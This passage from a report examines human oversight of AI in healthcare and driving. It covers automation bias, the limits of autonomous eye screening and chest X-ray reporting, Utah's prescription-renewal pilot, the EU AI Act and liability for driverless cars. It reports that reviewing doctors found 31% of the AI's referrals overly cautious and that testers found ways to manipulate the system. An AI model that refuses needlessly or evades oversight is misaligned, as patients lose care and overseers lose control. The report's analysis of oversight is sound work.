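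| AI errors | Share the supervisor catches | Errors caught | Errors left | Cases checked per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 | 25 |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 | 333 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 | 10,000 |

Patients are better off with each improvement, so this is no argument for a worse AI. But a hospital that assumed its staff would keep catching 80% of errors would expect 20 to go uncaught after the first improvement, when 70 would. Anyone who estimates a supervised system's safety by multiplying the machine's error rate by the supervisor's usual miss rate can make this mistake.

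How steeply the supervisor's share falls is uncertain. The pathologists were rarely misled by an AI that was wrong only 2.3% of the time, which suggests that people can stay vigilant despite a low error rate when they still have to examine every slide. The Tempe operator had no such task to keep her occupied. Measuring the effect would require varying the AI's error rate while keeping the work the same, and none of these studies did that.

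Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, questions whether fading skills matter at all. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, he says new technology has made many old medical skills obsolete without harm. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London who published an editorial alongside the Polish study, replies that AI differs from earlier tools because it needs long-term human supervision. Its performance can worsen as the world changes after it is trained.

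Ahmad's point is stronger for some tasks than for others. A hospital can detect a gradual decline by checking a sample of results against later diagnoses, which requires a few skilled people and good records. A driver must handle a failure alone and within seconds, possibly after years in which the car has never needed help.

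## Where has the human been removed, and where does the law require one?

Driverless taxis are the best-known AI systems that act without a person checking each decision, but regulators have also allowed a few in medicine. These read eye photographs, report normal chest X-rays and renew prescriptions. Each is used only for certain patients, and those restrictions are a large part of the argument for letting it work alone.

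### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, before the patient notices anything. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy. According to Muoio's *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy*, it was the first AI diagnostic system on the US market that could give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

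The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* limits IDx-DR to adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy, and to photographs from one model of camera. It also excludes pregnant patients, whose retinopathy can worsen quickly, and people with persistent vision loss or a history of surgery, laser treatment or injections in the eye.

A primary care practice uploads the photographs, and the software gives a result only if the image quality is good enough, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. If the software finds more than mild retinopathy, it tells the practice to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it recommends another screening in a year, according to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*.

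The company tested the software on 900 patients in primary care, 819 of whom had complete results.

| | Software referred | Software cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or no retinopathy | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The software had a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The Hospitalist gives the same percentages but wrongly describes the target as mild retinopathy. The trial compared the software with expert graders who had more detailed images, so it doesn't show whether an eye doctor in an ordinary clinic would have done better.

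Many patients, though, would otherwise have had no examination. Malvina Eydelman, then responsible for eye devices at the FDA, said that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. A flawless eye doctor who examined 50 of every 100 people with diabetic eye disease would diagnose all 50. If the software examined 90 of the 100 at their usual practice, it would find about 79.

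A later randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024) supports this argument. It offered the AI examination to people with diabetes aged 8 to 21, many of them too young to be covered by the FDA's authorisation. Everyone in the AI group had an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor in the usual way. But only 16 of the 25 with an abnormal AI result then saw a specialist.

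The FDA warns that IDx-DR detects no eye disease other than retinopathy. An eye doctor looking for retinopathy might also notice glaucoma, but a trial that measures only retinopathy can't count the glaucoma cases the software misses. The FDA later cleared an updated version, again only for retinopathy.

### Chest X-rays with nothing to report

In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which writes a report by itself only when it classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence. Every other X-ray goes to a radiologist. When a hospital adopts ChestLink, Oxipit plans to start by testing it on past X-rays, then have people check its reports for a period.

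Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran the software on past X-rays of 1,529 adults from four Danish hospitals. It would have reported 130 of these cases without human review. Ten of those 130 showed an abnormality, one of them critical.

Overall, the software missed 0.9% of abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports missed 28%. Radiologists often leave out minor or long-known findings, so that comparison probably overstates the software's advantage. The software also saved little time, because it passed 91% of the X-rays to a radiologist. A clinic with healthier patients would save more time, since 72% of these X-rays were abnormal.

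ChestLink is designed to err towards suspecting an abnormality. If it does so wrongly, a radiologist reads an extra X-ray. The dangerous error is when it classifies an unfamiliar image as normal with high confidence. As described earlier, a confidence threshold is a poor defence against that.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

The American state of Utah lets AI companies apply for temporary relief from state rules. Its first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process:

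1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a national prescription network.
3. It asks about the condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests.
4. It either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor, for example because the information conflicts or the patient may be having complications.

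The AI may not start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug such as an opioid. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to one. Even so, the list of 192 permitted medicines includes higher-risk ones, among them blood thinners such as apixaban. The state has since removed two medicines, butalbital (for headaches) and flecainide (for abnormal heart rhythms), according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

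Before the trial, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term medicine, so Utah required a phased trial. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second, doctors check every renewal afterwards, and in the third they check 5% to 10% a month. The first phase originally covered 250 patients, but the state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines.

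In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

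Of every 100 requests, the doctors held back about six that the AI would have sent to the pharmacy, usually to ask for more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed those requests. The state reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the AI's recommendations, but because one approval was enough, the second review could only raise that figure. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the requests, using information the AI had gathered. The state has begun an independent review.

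These figures measure agreement, not whether patients did better. After three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found possible ways to manipulate the system.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that the state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address the later phases, which were the board's main concern.

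Utah went further in October 2026, when it began letting an app from Nolla Health start new acne prescriptions, though only from a list of eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance.

### How much of the task is left

| | Cases the AI may decide | Cases it may not | Route to a doctor |
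|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy | Eye symptoms, past eye treatment, pregnancy | Referral after a positive result |
| ChestLink | X-rays it is highly confident are normal | All other X-rays | Radiologist reads the image |
| Doctronic | Renewals of listed medicines | New medicines, changed doses, controlled drugs | Referral by the AI, the patient or the pharmacist |

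All three developers excluded unusual patients before the AI made a decision. IDx-DR mostly uses entry rules to do this, and ChestLink uses the AI's own confidence. With Doctronic, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the medicine.

Some unusual patients will still look routine. A patient who doesn't mention a new symptom to Doctronic's AI may get a prescription renewal that a doctor with the full medical record would refuse. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether the pilot should require access to that record.

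A narrow trial also gives little information about how reliably an app identifies patients who must go straight to a doctor. To advance, Nolla's app must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and miss none of these patients, known as "hard stops", according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Suppose ten of the first 100 patients are hard stops and the app catches them all. An app that misses 26% of hard stops would still catch all ten about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The trial would need many more hard stops before a perfect record was good evidence that the app rarely misses them.

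### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Utah reduces human review as evidence accumulates. The European Union instead requires that people be able to oversee any AI system it classes as high-risk, a category that includes AI in many medical devices. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
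- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

These measures must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Software like ChestLink could plausibly comply if radiologists monitored its results and could correct a report or switch the software off. Regulators have not yet settled how much monitoring is enough. The requirement about automation bias looks weakest, because the experiments described earlier suggest general warnings do little to prevent it.

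The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under existing EU safety law, such as medical devices. Cars are largely outside Article 14 because separate vehicle-approval rules cover them.

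### When a doctor's review exempts the software

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a program can free it from FDA regulation. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
- It works from medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
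- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA relaxed its reading of this law in January 2026. It had previously expected exempt software to offer several options. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

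The exemption requires that a doctor be able to review the reasons for a recommendation, but it doesn't require evidence that doctors do so or that their review helps. In the dermatology experiment, doctors could inspect the AI's sources but still changed some correct answers to its wrong ones. The exemption also gives developers a reason to keep a doctor nominally in charge, because software that decides alone faces stricter rules.

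IDx-DR analyses images, so it can't use the exemption. Doctronic's system deals directly with patients, so it doesn't easily fit the exemption either. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

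### Who answers for a driverless car?

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to name on it. Since July, regulations that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) completed in April 2026 have allowed police to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company. The DMV can then restrict the size of the company's fleet or where, when and how fast its cars drive, without withdrawing its permit. The DMV used its powers over Waymo in the November freeway ban.

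California also requires human help in emergencies. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official order. These rules let people stop or move a car, but they don't require anyone to watch it drive.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, requires each self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act also distinguishes two kinds of journey.

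If the car may need a person to take over, that person is the "user-in-charge". They can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but they must respond when the car signals them to take over, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If nobody on board needs to be able to drive, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

British law is clearer than California's rules about the person in the driver's seat, who isn't responsible for missing a hazard after the system has told them to stop watching. California's rules are more specific about what a fleet operator must do within seconds or minutes. They already govern large fleets, while the British system has little record so far because the government plans to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

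### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly lack the ability these policies depend on, which is to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and override it at the right times. The policies can then make matters worse, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that someone is checking it, and blame that person when it fails.

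The crash in Tempe shows how blame can fall on the supervisor. The safety board faulted Uber as well as the operator, but prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, so there was some basis for blaming her, but Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly.

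Green's claim about ability is too broad for medicine. The endoscopists and pathologists described earlier caught many AI errors, and the London arbiters removed thousands of false alarms. But his proposed remedy doesn't depend on that claim. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

By that standard, Utah has tested only half of its arrangement, because it measures how often doctors agree with the AI but not how often they notice an unsafe renewal. The final phase also does little to protect individual patients. If the AI wrongly renewed 20 of 10,000 prescriptions, a 10% sample would include about two of them, and those two patients would already have the medicine. The sample could still reveal a trend.

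### Responsibility without better accuracy

Defenders of oversight reply that patients need a person involved for reasons besides accuracy. They need someone to hold responsible if a bad prescription harms them, an alternative if they don't want an AI to decide, and someone with the authority to change a decision they think was wrong.

The party held accountable doesn't have to review each case. The British law places the duty on a company because a company can change the software, which a supervisor usually can't. Utah tries to hold both a company and a person accountable. Companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves, patients keep their right to sue, and a licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription.

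A doctor's name on the prescription may mean less than it seems to. Under the Doctronic agreement, the state won't enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, if that doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This answers part of Green's concern by sparing doctors blame for decisions they didn't make, but it also means they take on little professional risk by being named. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford University, has criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's own accountability if a prescribing error injures someone.

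Consent and appeal do require a person the patient can reach. Doctronic must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and users can ask for a doctor instead. EU data protection law gives people a similar right to human intervention and to contest the result when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. A doctor who handles an appeal may be better able to improve the decision than one who approves hundreds of routine renewals, because the patient's objection can include information the AI didn't have.
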